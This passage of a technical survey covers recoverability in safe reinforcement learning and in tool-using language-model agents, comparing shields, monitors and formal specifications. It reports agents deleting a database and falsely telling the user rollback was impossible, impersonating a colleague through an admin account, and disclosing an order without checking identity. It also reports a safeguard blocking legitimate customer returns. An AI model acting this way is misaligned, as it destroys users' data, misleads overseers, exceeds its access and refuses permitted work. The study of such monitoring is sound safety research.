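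"Recoverable" here describes a system that has not yet violated anything. If the safe set contains only the states where φ holds, even C in the database is not recoverable, although one command repairs it. To apply the definition to the database, the designer must define the safe set with a weaker condition than φ.

Suppose the safe set contains every state except L, and the invariant set contains only N. In B, the backup policy tries to restore the data at each step. Each step has a 0.6 probability of returning the system to N, a 0.39 probability of changing nothing, and a 0.01 probability that the data backup expires and the system enters L. The probability of returning to N within two steps is 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.834. With no time limit, the probability of returning before the data backup expires is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.01), or about 0.984.

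| Steps allowed | Restored | Lost | Still in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.834 | 0.014 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| no limit | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0 |

If the designer tolerates a 5% chance of failure, B is not recoverable for N = 2 but is recoverable for N = 4. With N = 2, the 15.2% of runs still in B count as failures, although the backup policy would save nearly all of them. If the designer tolerates only 1%, B is not recoverable for any N, because 1.6% of runs eventually end in L. EFφ is true in B in all these cases.

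### A risk budget for each step

A small risk at every step can add up to a large one over a long run. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore divide the total permitted risk ε into a budget εₜ for each step t. The safety theorem states that the system stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε if three conditions hold:

- The backup policy never leaves the invariant set once it is inside.
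- Every run starts in the invariant set, which lies inside the safe set.
- The budgets add up to ε.

The proof uses the fact that whenever the learned policy acts, the backup policy can still return the system to the invariant set, except with probability εₜ. These probabilities sum to at most ε. The proof holds for any learned policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions.

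If each of 200 steps has a risk budget of 0.0001, the total risk is at most 2%. For an endless run, the budgets must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, for example in proportion to 1/(t + 1)².

Giving every step an equal budget can be very restrictive. If a database agent is allowed a 5% probability of losing the data over 1,000 steps, each step gets a budget of 0.005%. The shield then never allows a deletion that leads to B, although one such deletion would use only a third of the total budget.

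The shield estimates the risk using a model of the system, which it learns from data with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts how the state will change and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is greater where data are scarce. From these predictions, the shield computes an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps. The learned policy may act if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

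The alternative is to simulate many random futures and count the failures. To confirm a risk below 0.0001 with 99% confidence, about 46,000 simulations must all succeed. (The paper gives the risk budget as 0.00001 in several places, but the figure of 46,000, most of the reported safety bounds and the listed settings fit 0.0001.) In a speed test with N = 100, computing and checking the ellipsoids took 6.5 seconds, while running 5,000 simulations took 116 seconds.

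### Ten simulated tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, including the cart and pole, a car that must climb out of a valley without hitting a wall, and a point that moves around obstacles. In the obstacle tasks, the backup policy brakes. The table gives the average reward for four of the tasks, followed by the proportion of safe runs at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
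|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, with reward for moving | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

DMPS also checks a backup policy, but it requires exact knowledge of the dynamics, so Goodall and Belardinelli removed all noise and disturbances when they tested it. CPO and PPO-Lag have no shield and limit only the average number of violations. In the obstacle task, PPO-Lag collected the most reward but was never safe.

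The Gaussian-process shield was safe in every final test on all ten tasks. It also had the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods in seven of those tasks, counting two ties. In the first row of the table, however, CPO earned about five times as much reward as the shield, with 2% of its runs unsafe.

The Hopper result shows how much the method depends on the backup policy. The robot is meant to hop forward, but its invariant set was so small that the shield rejected the learned policy at every step. The reward of 1,000 came from one point for each step the robot stayed upright under the backup policy.

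### Rules that depend on the past

A fixed safe set cannot express a rule such as "restore the service within two steps", because whether B is acceptable depends on how long the service has been down. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli extend the method to regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognize. These properties include the deadline template but not the progress template, which has no bad prefixes.

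The method combines the environment with the automaton. Each state of this product is a pair, consisting of the environment's state and the automaton's. For the deadline template with k = 2, the automaton counts how many positions in a row φ has been false, and the third one takes it to a permanent "violated" state. T2 = N B B B N … then becomes

(N, 0), (B, 1), (B, 2), (B, violated), (N, violated), …

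The shield only has to keep the system out of the "violated" states. In (B, 1), the backup policy has two attempts left and meets the deadline with probability 0.834. In (B, 2), it has one attempt left, and the probability is 0.6. The figure 0.834 is correct if two steps is a real deadline, but it understates the chance of recovery if two steps is only how far the shield looks ahead. A recovery after the deadline again counts the same as no recovery.

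RECREG learns a backup policy that minimizes the probability of ever violating the rule, while a second policy learns to collect reward. It does not need a ready-made backup policy or an invariant set. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the risk budget for that step. This check does not require the system to return to any particular state.

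When the shield rejects an action, RECREG assigns that action a value of zero. This is the lowest possible value, because rewards can't be negative in this part of the theory, so the second policy learns to stop proposing the action.

### The risk of the backup policy itself

RECREG's safety theorem resembles the earlier one but doesn't require runs to start in an invariant set. It requires only that the backup policy's risk at the start be below ε and that the budgets add up to at most ε. These conditions are not enough, because the system can incur both the backup policy's risk and the budgeted risk.

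Suppose a run starts in B, the rule is G¬L, ε is 2%, and the designer assigns the whole 2% budget to the eleventh step. The backup policy's risk is 1.6%, so the first condition holds. The backup policy acts for ten steps and almost always restores the data. At the eleventh step, the shield allows the agent to delete the data again because the risk is again only 1.6%. The total risk is then about 3.3%, which exceeds ε. The theorem becomes correct if the risk at the start also counts against the total. The earlier theorem avoids the problem because the backup policy has no risk inside the invariant set.

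For practical use, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest updating the budget during the run instead of fixing it in advance. Subtracting the whole future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly, so they subtract only the risk of a violation at that step. If the budget is 5%, one restore attempt in B reduces it by 1 percentage point, not 1.6. If the attempt changes nothing, the agent has about 4% left for the next step.

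### Results for RECREG

RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them by counting what happened after each action, and the model-free mode estimates the risk directly. The table shows the results for a small version of Pacman with a target safety probability of 0.99.

| Method | Average reward | Proportion of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
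| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 0.984 |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 0.894 |
| Learning without a shield | 0.989 | 0.396 |

Only the exact mode reached the target. Without known probabilities, the shield either blocked so many actions that the agent earned almost no reward or allowed too many violations.

Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG matches the required safety in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in larger environments. But by the averages in their tables, the model-based and model-free modes each reached the target in five of nine tasks, though some of the misses are within the margin of error. Ordinary learning with a penalty for violations reached it in four tasks and usually missed by more than the model-free mode did.

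They also tested a version of RECREG with neural networks on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which has the form of a recovery deadline:

G(diver → F≤30 surface).

Before each move, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in a learned model of the game. It reduced the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000, while the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700. An earlier shield of the same kind had a slightly lower violation rate (2.0) but a lower score (2,480).

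The safety theorem does not cover this experiment. Each step has a budget of 0.01 and a game can last 27,000 steps, so the budgets can add up to 270, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

In three robot navigation tasks, the shield also reduced violations but lowered the reward. In the hardest task, the violation rate fell from 0.188 to 0.021 and the reward from 20.6 to 7.9.

### Switching controllers with a recovery deadline

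Engineers used backup controllers long before these two papers. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a switch gives control to an advanced controller while the system is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which a verified baseline controller is certain to satisfy the specification. In 2023, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues added deadlines to the specification in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. As far as they know, they were the first to do so.

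Their example has two connected water tanks. Water flows into the left tank and drains from the right one. Neither tank may ever hold more than 0.8 metres of water. If the level x₂ in the right tank falls to 0.12 metres, it must reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units:

G(x₂ ≤ 0.12 → F[0,30] (x₂ ≥ 0.3)).

If φ means that the level is above 0.12 metres, this formula allows violations of φ but requires recovery from each one. The recoverable region can therefore include states where the tank is already too low, if the baseline controller can still refill it in time. The higher target of 0.3 metres also provides some durability, because the water has to fall 0.18 metres before the next violation.

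To find the region, software starts from a small range of water levels and computes every state that the baseline controller can reach from there, until no new ones appear. It also checks that none of these states breaks the specification. Because the computation overestimates what can happen, the region it finds is smaller than the true one, and the switch would often take control from the advanced controller unnecessarily.

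Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge the region while the system runs. When the advanced controller is about to leave the region, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller would still succeed from the next state. If the proof works, that state and all states reachable from it join the region. In the example, the region grew in different directions depending on whether the advanced controller added no water, a constant amount or a random amount.

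This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it holds only if the model of the tanks is correct. Somebody also has to write that model, a step the two 2026 methods are designed to avoid.

### Errors in the learned model

The Gaussian-process shield allowed some violations early in training, before its model had enough data. The safety guarantee applies only once the model's error estimates are reliable, and it relies on the assumptions that the dynamics are smooth and the predicted states follow a normal distribution.

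Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption with 5,000 simulated states at each future step. In the first obstacle task, the distribution failed the test at 13 of 21 steps. Most of the deviations were small, but the shield's guarantee depends on events that happen once in 10,000 cases, and 5,000 samples give little information about events that rare.

The ellipsoids can also be too small for the proof, which assumes that each one contains a proportion 1 − εₜ of the possible states. By default, they extend to 3.82 standard deviations. That radius covers about 99.99% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only about 99.4% in the four dimensions of the cart and pole and about 80% in the Hopper's eleven. States outside an ellipsoid may still be safe, so the real risk can be much lower than these figures suggest, but the proof doesn't establish the stated bound.

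An error in the model can also make a dangerous state look recoverable. RECREG checks for violations only within a limited horizon, and a short horizon makes it too permissive, the opposite of the effect on the Gaussian-process shield. With a budget of 1.5%, a shield that checks two steps ahead from B calculates a 1.4% risk of loss and allows the agent to go there, although the full risk is 1.6%. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the horizon is long enough to detect every risk above the budget, which would take three steps in this example.

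The model-based mode also needs accurate transition probabilities. If the estimated risk may be wrong by up to ε′, the shield allows an action only when the estimate is at least ε′ below the budget. To guarantee this accuracy, the agent must try every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the horizon, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the estimates are worse than this. For H = 30 and ε′ = 0.01, the first factor alone is 9 million.

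A database agent can't practice that much. After 50 restore attempts in B, there is a 60% chance that the backup has never expired. If it hasn't, an estimate based on counting would put the risk of loss at zero. The agent can correct the estimate only by returning to B, and each visit has a 1.6% chance of ending in L. A company that has lost its only backup can't start again from N, whereas a simulation can reset the pole to upright after it falls.

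## Tool-using AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

In the database example, L is irreversible because the model has no transition out of it. A language-model agent calls tools, such as "delete this file" or "send this email", that affect files, accounts and services belonging to many companies, and nobody has a transition model of all of them. Designers therefore usually label the actions instead of the states, which means somebody decides in advance which tool calls can be undone.

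### Four classes of actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) provides one such set of labels. It deals with users who change their request while the agent is working, so some finished steps no longer fit the request. How hard it is to adapt depends on what those steps did to the world.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | the action changes nothing outside the agent | reading a file |
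| Reversible | another action restores the previous state exactly | creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | no exact inverse exists, but a later action makes the result acceptable | booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | no compensation exists, or it costs too much | deleting unique data that has no backup |

The first name, "idempotent", is misleading because Zhai and colleagues use it for read-only actions. The word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, which includes many actions that change the world, such as setting a password.

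The other three classes differ in which states the system can reach afterwards. After a reversible action, it can return to the state it was in before. After a compensable action, it can reach only some other state in which φ holds. After an irreversible action, it can't reach any such state at an acceptable cost. The acceptable cost depends on who pays, so the same loss of data may be compensable for a bank and irreversible for a small shop.

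A fixed label for each tool can also be wrong because how far an action can be undone depends on the state. In the database, the same deletion command is reversible if the backup is current, compensable if the backup is three months old, and irreversible if there is no backup. Even creating a file is reversible only if it doesn't overwrite another file with the same name. EFφ avoids this problem because software computes it separately for each state, but the computation requires the transition model that is missing here.

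### Compensation and its origin in sagas

Compensation comes from database research. A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. This works badly for a transaction that lasts hours, because the database may have to lock other users out of the data the whole time. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction written in advance.

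Suppose a saga books a flight, a hotel and a car. If no car is available, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. These compensations don't restore the earlier state, since the airline may keep a fee and may have turned another customer away while the seat was taken. The saga guarantees only that either every step takes effect or compensations run for the completed steps, and it relies on those compensations to succeed.

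Zhai and colleagues apply this idea in a program called the Revision Absorber. When the user changes the request, a language model searches the agent's compensable and irreversible actions for the first one that conflicts with the new request. The program keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates what came after, and replans the rest. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, no method can satisfy the request fully. Zhai and colleagues present this as a proposition, but it follows directly from the definition of an irreversible action, so its reliability depends on how accurately the actions are labelled.

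They also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. They claim that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) · n actions with unavoidable costs. This is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If one of four tools is irreversible, the claim implies an average of at least 25 such actions in a run of 100 steps, but a careful agent might never call that tool.

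The experiments used three simulated office tasks, such as planning an event. Immediately after the agent's first compensable action, the user made a new request that contradicted it. A second language model scored each result from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Average score | Finished steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (agent had the new request from the start) | 3.79 | 0 |
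| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Compensate everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue with the new request, without compensation | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded far fewer steps, although it used more tokens in total (about 137,000 per run, compared with 117,000). It had only a small advantage over simply continuing, and none at the reversibility ratios where compensation should matter most. At a ratio of 0.5, the Absorber scored 2.84 and continuing scored 2.96, while at 0.25 both scored 2.92. This breakdown by ratio doesn't match the overall averages, so it may cover different runs. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07 and ignoring the new request scored 2.08.

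The tools in these tests are simulated and have their labels built in, so the results don't show what happens when a label is wrong or a compensation fails.

### Looking for the way back before acting

POLAR, a program by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), looks for a recovery path before the agent acts. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call that would change something, POLAR consults a hand-written list of how each tool's effects relate to other tools. An entry can state that:

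- another call exactly undoes this one;
- the call is undoable as long as a certain condition holds;
- another call partly compensates for it, at a stated loss;
- the call permanently uses something up, such as a single-use voucher;
- the call has an effect outside the system, such as an email.

POLAR checks the conditions against the current data and assembles a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed call. Each step is scored from 0 to 1, and the sequence's score is its lowest step score. POLAR blocks the proposed call if the sequence scores below 0.80 or if no sequence exists.

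The score for an exact inverse is the list author's confidence in the entry. The score for a compensation is that confidence multiplied by 1 minus the loss. If the confidence is 0.95, a compensation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and the call goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks it. The last two kinds of entry always score 0.

Suppose the list for the database marks a deletion as reversible while a backup exists. POLAR then allows a deletion in N, but in B it blocks a second deletion that would destroy the backup. The decision correctly depends on the state, and it resembles a check that EFφ will still be true after the call. Like EFφ, POLAR requires only that recovery remain possible. The agent may delete the data and never restore them, or leave the service misconfigured forever as in T3. POLAR also can't prevent the backup from expiring, because expiry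 isn't a tool call.

Kang and colleagues describe the recovery path as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will succeed, and POLAR never tests it. If the list had wrongly shown PocketOS's backups as surviving the deletion of its database, POLAR could have approved the call that deleted both.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the strongest model's reward fell from 0.660 to 0.541. For the shop, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange because both have effects outside the system, although customers can be entitled to returns and exchanges.

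One experiment casts doubt on whether the recovery path contributed to the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's list contains none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. Searching for a recovery path may therefore be no better than refusing nearly everything. The reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

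### Rules about the order of tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls. One of its rules for an online shop requires the agent to identify the customer and confirm that an order belongs to them before looking it up. When the agent proposes a call, a solver determines whether the run could still satisfy all the rules if the call went ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call before it executes, and the language model generates another.

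On simulated tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, which never lets a forbidden call run, and it covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. The increase in completed tasks, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, is more informative.

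The rule about identifying customers only forbids a violation. But Agent-C's language can also express a form of recovery:

After(delete(data = x), True, restore(data = y), x == y)

The progress template for tool calls, G(delete → F restore), requires the agent to call "restore" for the same data at some point after every deletion.

An "After" rule can't refer to the output of the later call, because that output doesn't exist yet when Agent-C checks the rule. The rule therefore requires the agent only to attempt a restore. If the backup has expired, a failed attempt still satisfies the rule even though the database stays in L.

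Agent-C also cannot enforce the rule at any point. The agent could still call "restore" later in the run, so Agent-C does not block the deletion or any delay in restoring. If the agent tries to finish without the restore, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove compliance only for runs that end normally, so their proof does not cover this case.

### Auditing and intervention with LTL

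TRAC, the system in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), uses LTL itself, so it can express the progress, deadline and stability templates. At each step, a labeller, often a language model, determines which conditions are true. TRAC then rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the run must satisfy, as in the earlier example where F≤2 φ became F≤1 φ.

In one of the paper's examples, a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. This requirement has the same form as the progress template, so TRAC can never report a late payment. Other examples are prohibitions, such as not shipping a product before the customer has paid.

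A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole log and ask whether the agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with artificial logs in which one event had to follow another. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models were accurate on the simple rule but had similar problems with a more complex one. In logs of agents' behaviour, small models that only labelled the events for TRAC detected violations better than the largest models that judged the whole log.

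Because a violated formula stays violated, one version of TRAC restarts the monitor after each violation. If the monitor restarts with Gφ each time, it reports one violation on T1, three on T2, and one at every step from position 1 onward on T3 and T4. The number of reports therefore measures how long the service was down. The restart resets the monitor but leaves the database unchanged.

Another version tries to prevent violations. It samples several continuations of the agent's behaviour to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it can choose the safest of several outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or hand control to another model instructed only to follow the rules. In three text-based environments, at least one of these methods reduced violations for every model tested, without a significant loss in task performance.

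With the deadline template, this version could encourage recovery. As the deadline for restoring the database approaches, TRAC would predict a violation and could remind the agent to restore the backup. However, the sampled continuations contain only the agent's own outputs, with no new input from the environment, so TRAC can't use them to predict that the backup is about to expire.

### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

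A common remedy for an agent's mistake is to restore its conversation, notes and plans to an earlier checkpoint. This doesn't retract emails or payments, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

In one reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint could have removed the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but not the new account name or the message. The name change is reversible, but the message is at best compensable, by sending a correction.

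Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. A language model did the analysis and marked fewer than half of its records as high confidence.

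Research has paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds that these works focus more on storing and retrieving the information than on governing or recovering it. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability". It also includes commitments and effects in the outside world in what such an agent must track. Because the finding is about research, it doesn't show how many commercial products can undo an agent's actions.

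### A deletion that the agent wrongly called final

In the Replit incident of July 2025, the agent itself labeled its action "irreversible" and wrongly told the user that a rollback would not work.

A false label like this can become true. If the user had believed the agent and stopped trying to recover the data, the backup might have expired, moving the system from B to L. If a monitor had used the agent's statement to set the condition "lost", G¬lost would have been violated, and restoring the data would not have undone the violation.

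The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because an agent that wrongly reports a working backup gives people a reason to delete more. In either case, a language model's statement about recovery is a prediction. A trial restore into a separate copy is a much better source for the label, because it shows whether the backup works without touching the live data.

### A disclosure that ends but remains

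The second case, a disclosure, comes from a test by Kamath and colleagues with a simulated customer, so no real person's data leaked. The customer, using the name Sofia Li, asked to return a camera and gave an order number. DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's behaviour against written policies, was supposed to enforce the shop's rules, but the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first checking who was asking.

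Suppose the shop notices the mistake and closes the conversation. From then on, no unidentified person has access to the order, so a rule against such access holds again. But if the person was an impostor, they still know what they read.

The database example needs one more state to represent this. Let φ also require that only authorised people can read the data, and add a state D, in which an outsider can read customer records. The system can enter D from N, and it returns to N when somebody withdraws the access. The new test case is

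T5 = N D N N …

φ holds at the same positions in T5 as in T1 = N C N N …, the repaired misconfiguration, so every formula over φ has the same truth value on both traces. Branching time separated T3 from T4, but it doesn't separate T1 from T5, because EFφ is true at every position of both. The system can return to φ, but it can't undo the fact that someone has read the records.

### A variable for lasting harm

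The solution is to record the harm in a variable that stays true once something sets it. Let e be true at any step where an outsider reads customer records, and let h mean that this has happened at least once:

(h ↔ e) ∧ G(Xh ↔ (h ∨ Xe)).

The first part sets the initial value of h. The second makes h true at the next step exactly when h is already true or a disclosure happens at that next step. On T5, assuming the outsider reads the records at position 1, h is false at position 0 and true from position 1 on.

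The specification can now require G¬h alongside a recovery formula such as GFφ. Some proposals for safe AI also separate these two kinds of requirement. The specification can also use φ ∧ ¬h as the condition the system must return to.

| Formula | T1 = N C N N … | T5 = N D N N … | T4 = N B L L … |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFφ | true | true | false |
| FGφ | true | true | false |
| G(¬φ → F≤1 φ) | true | true | false |
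| G EFφ | true | true | false |
| G¬h | true | false | true |
| GF(φ ∧ ¬h) | true | false | false |
| G EF(φ ∧ ¬h) | true | false | false |

T4 satisfies G¬h because h records only disclosures. Lost data would need a second variable, such as "lost".

A specification evaluated on single traces doesn't need h, since G¬h is equivalent to G¬e, but h matters for methods that work with states. In the original model, T5 returns to the same state N in which it started, so the state doesn't record the disclosure. Adding h splits N into two states, one before any disclosure and one after. No path leads from the second back to the first, so a backward computation of EF(φ ∧ ¬h) now shows that the disclosure is irreversible.

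With a single variable, however, G¬h, like Gφ, gives the agent no reason to protect the remaining records after the first disclosure. A designer can use a separate variable hᵢ for each customer i and require every G¬hᵢ. If the agent discloses one customer's records, the requirements for the others still apply. For 1,000 customers, a monitor needs only 1,000 extra bits, but a method that lists every state may have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

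The specification can also require compensation. For example, G(e → F≤k notified) requires the company to notify the affected customer within k steps of a disclosure. The customer can then change a password or watch for fraud. This may make the outcome more acceptable, but h stays true.

Somebody must still decide what sets h. If the logs record only that an outsider had access, not whether they read anything, the cautious choice is to set h as soon as access begins. A false alarm then stays on the record permanently unless a person can correct it. That correction should require evidence that nothing was disclosed, because φ becomes true again when the access ends, whether or not anything was disclosed.

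## Recovery clauses in the guaranteed-safe AI framework

POLAR and Agent-C depend on hand-written lists and rules because nobody has a complete model of what a tool-using agent can affect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI needs such a model because testing alone can't provide enough assurance. For example, to be 95% confident that an agent loses its data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a loss. Even then, the result would hold only if later runs resembled the tested ones.

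### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In their framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next.
- The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model.
- The verifier computes, bounds or estimates that number, which must lie in a permitted range.

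The world model uses sets of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. In the earlier backup-policy example, each restore attempt in B succeeded with probability 0.6, and the backup expired with probability 0.01. If the expiry probability could instead be anything from 0.005 to 0.02, the risk of eventually losing the data from B is between 0.8% and 3.2%, and a guarantee has to assume 3.2%.

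Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to write specifications. One is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces CTL's "every path" and "some path" with statements such as "with probability at least 0.99". The other is linear inequalities over the probabilities of reaching certain states. They use "safety" to cover more than properties with bad prefixes, so a specification can also require recovery.

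### What the programme's documents cover

Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up a £59 million programme around it. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and healthcare. One project applies the PRISM toolset for probabilistic verification to AI that manages business processes (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

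In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It is now providing £22 million for eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

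Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". The programme now focuses on open-source verification tools and is due to end in 2027.

Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 thesis proposes a recovery deadline or a separate limit for irreversible failure. When Ammann writes about "resilience", she means society's resilience, not a system's return to φ.

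A backup controller is the closest either document comes to recovery. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and, if any appear, letting a trusted backup controller bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the backup controller maintain a smaller core specification when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. G¬L would be a natural core specification for the database. But the designer would have to choose the safe state carefully, because a read-only mode is safe in N, but in B the backup may expire while the agent waits.

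The two documents differ on whether failing to repair something counts as harm. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Suppose a disk fault deletes the data and the agent ignores it until the backup expires. By this standard the agent has added no harm, because it did nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm as an outcome that is worse than a stated default and that a different action would have improved. If the default is a working database, the agent's inaction is harmful, because a restore would have saved the data.

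### Three policies and one number

The simplest number a specification could assign to a policy is the probability that the policy satisfies Gφ. Three policies for the database show what this probability leaves out. Each run contains at most one violation, and "in time" means within k steps.

| Policy | Runs with a violation | What follows | Probability of Gφ | Probability of G(¬φ → F≤k φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
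| 1 | 1% | always repaired in time | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | always ends in L | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 5% | always repaired in time | 0.95 | 1 |

Gφ ranks policies 1 and 2 equally, although policy 1 never loses the data and policy 2 loses them in one run in a hundred. It ranks policy 3 last, even though that policy never loses the data either. A designer who maximizes the probability of Gφ would therefore choose policy 2 over policy 3, accepting permanent losses to avoid short outages. The deadline template ranks policies 1 and 3 equally, above policy 2.

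### Two clauses with separate limits

A specification can name both concerns:

G¬L ∧ G(¬φ → F≤k φ)

As an ordinary formula, this is no stronger than its second clause. φ is false in L and nothing leads out, so every run that enters L also misses the deadline. The first clause becomes useful when each clause has its own probability limit, for example:

- The probability that a run enters L is at most 0.001%.
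- The probability that a run misses a repair deadline is at most 2%.

Policy 2 fails in 1% of runs, so it would pass a single limit of 2% on the whole formula. Under separate limits, it exceeds the first limit by a factor of 1,000, while policies 1 and 3 pass both. The limit on L has no effect unless it is the lower of the two.

Separate limits also discourage reckless repairs. Suppose an accidental deletion occurs in 1% of runs and the agent has two ways to restore the data. The fast method finishes in time but destroys the backup in 1% of attempts. The slow method always works but finishes one step late. Under the deadline template alone, the fast method is better because it satisfies the template with probability 0.9999, against 0.99 for the slow method. Separate limits rule out the fast method because it loses the data in 0.01% of all runs, ten times the limit on L, but they permit the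 slow method because it is allowed to miss the deadline in 1% of runs.

Both limits fit the framework. If the world model includes a counter of the steps since φ failed, "deadline missed" becomes a state, and each limit bounds the probability of reaching a state. For harm that remains after φ holds again, such as a disclosure, the first clause can use a persistent harm variable instead of L.

The limits need to apply to whole runs. PCTL requires a probability before each temporal operator, so its nearest formula says that, with probability 1, every violation has at least a 98% chance of repair within k steps. This is too strict about L, where the chance of repair is zero, because the formula fails if L is reachable at all. It can also be too lenient about deadlines. If a run contains 100 independent violations, each with a 98% chance of timely repair, the chance that all the repairs are on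 time is only 13%. The larger logic PCTL\* can put a single probability on the whole deadline template, as in an example from *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023), where at least 99% of runs must eventually answer every request.

The length of a run also matters, as it did for the per-step risk budgets of the reinforcement-learning shields. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps each guarantee meaningful, but the risks still add up across periods.

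### Costs instead of limits

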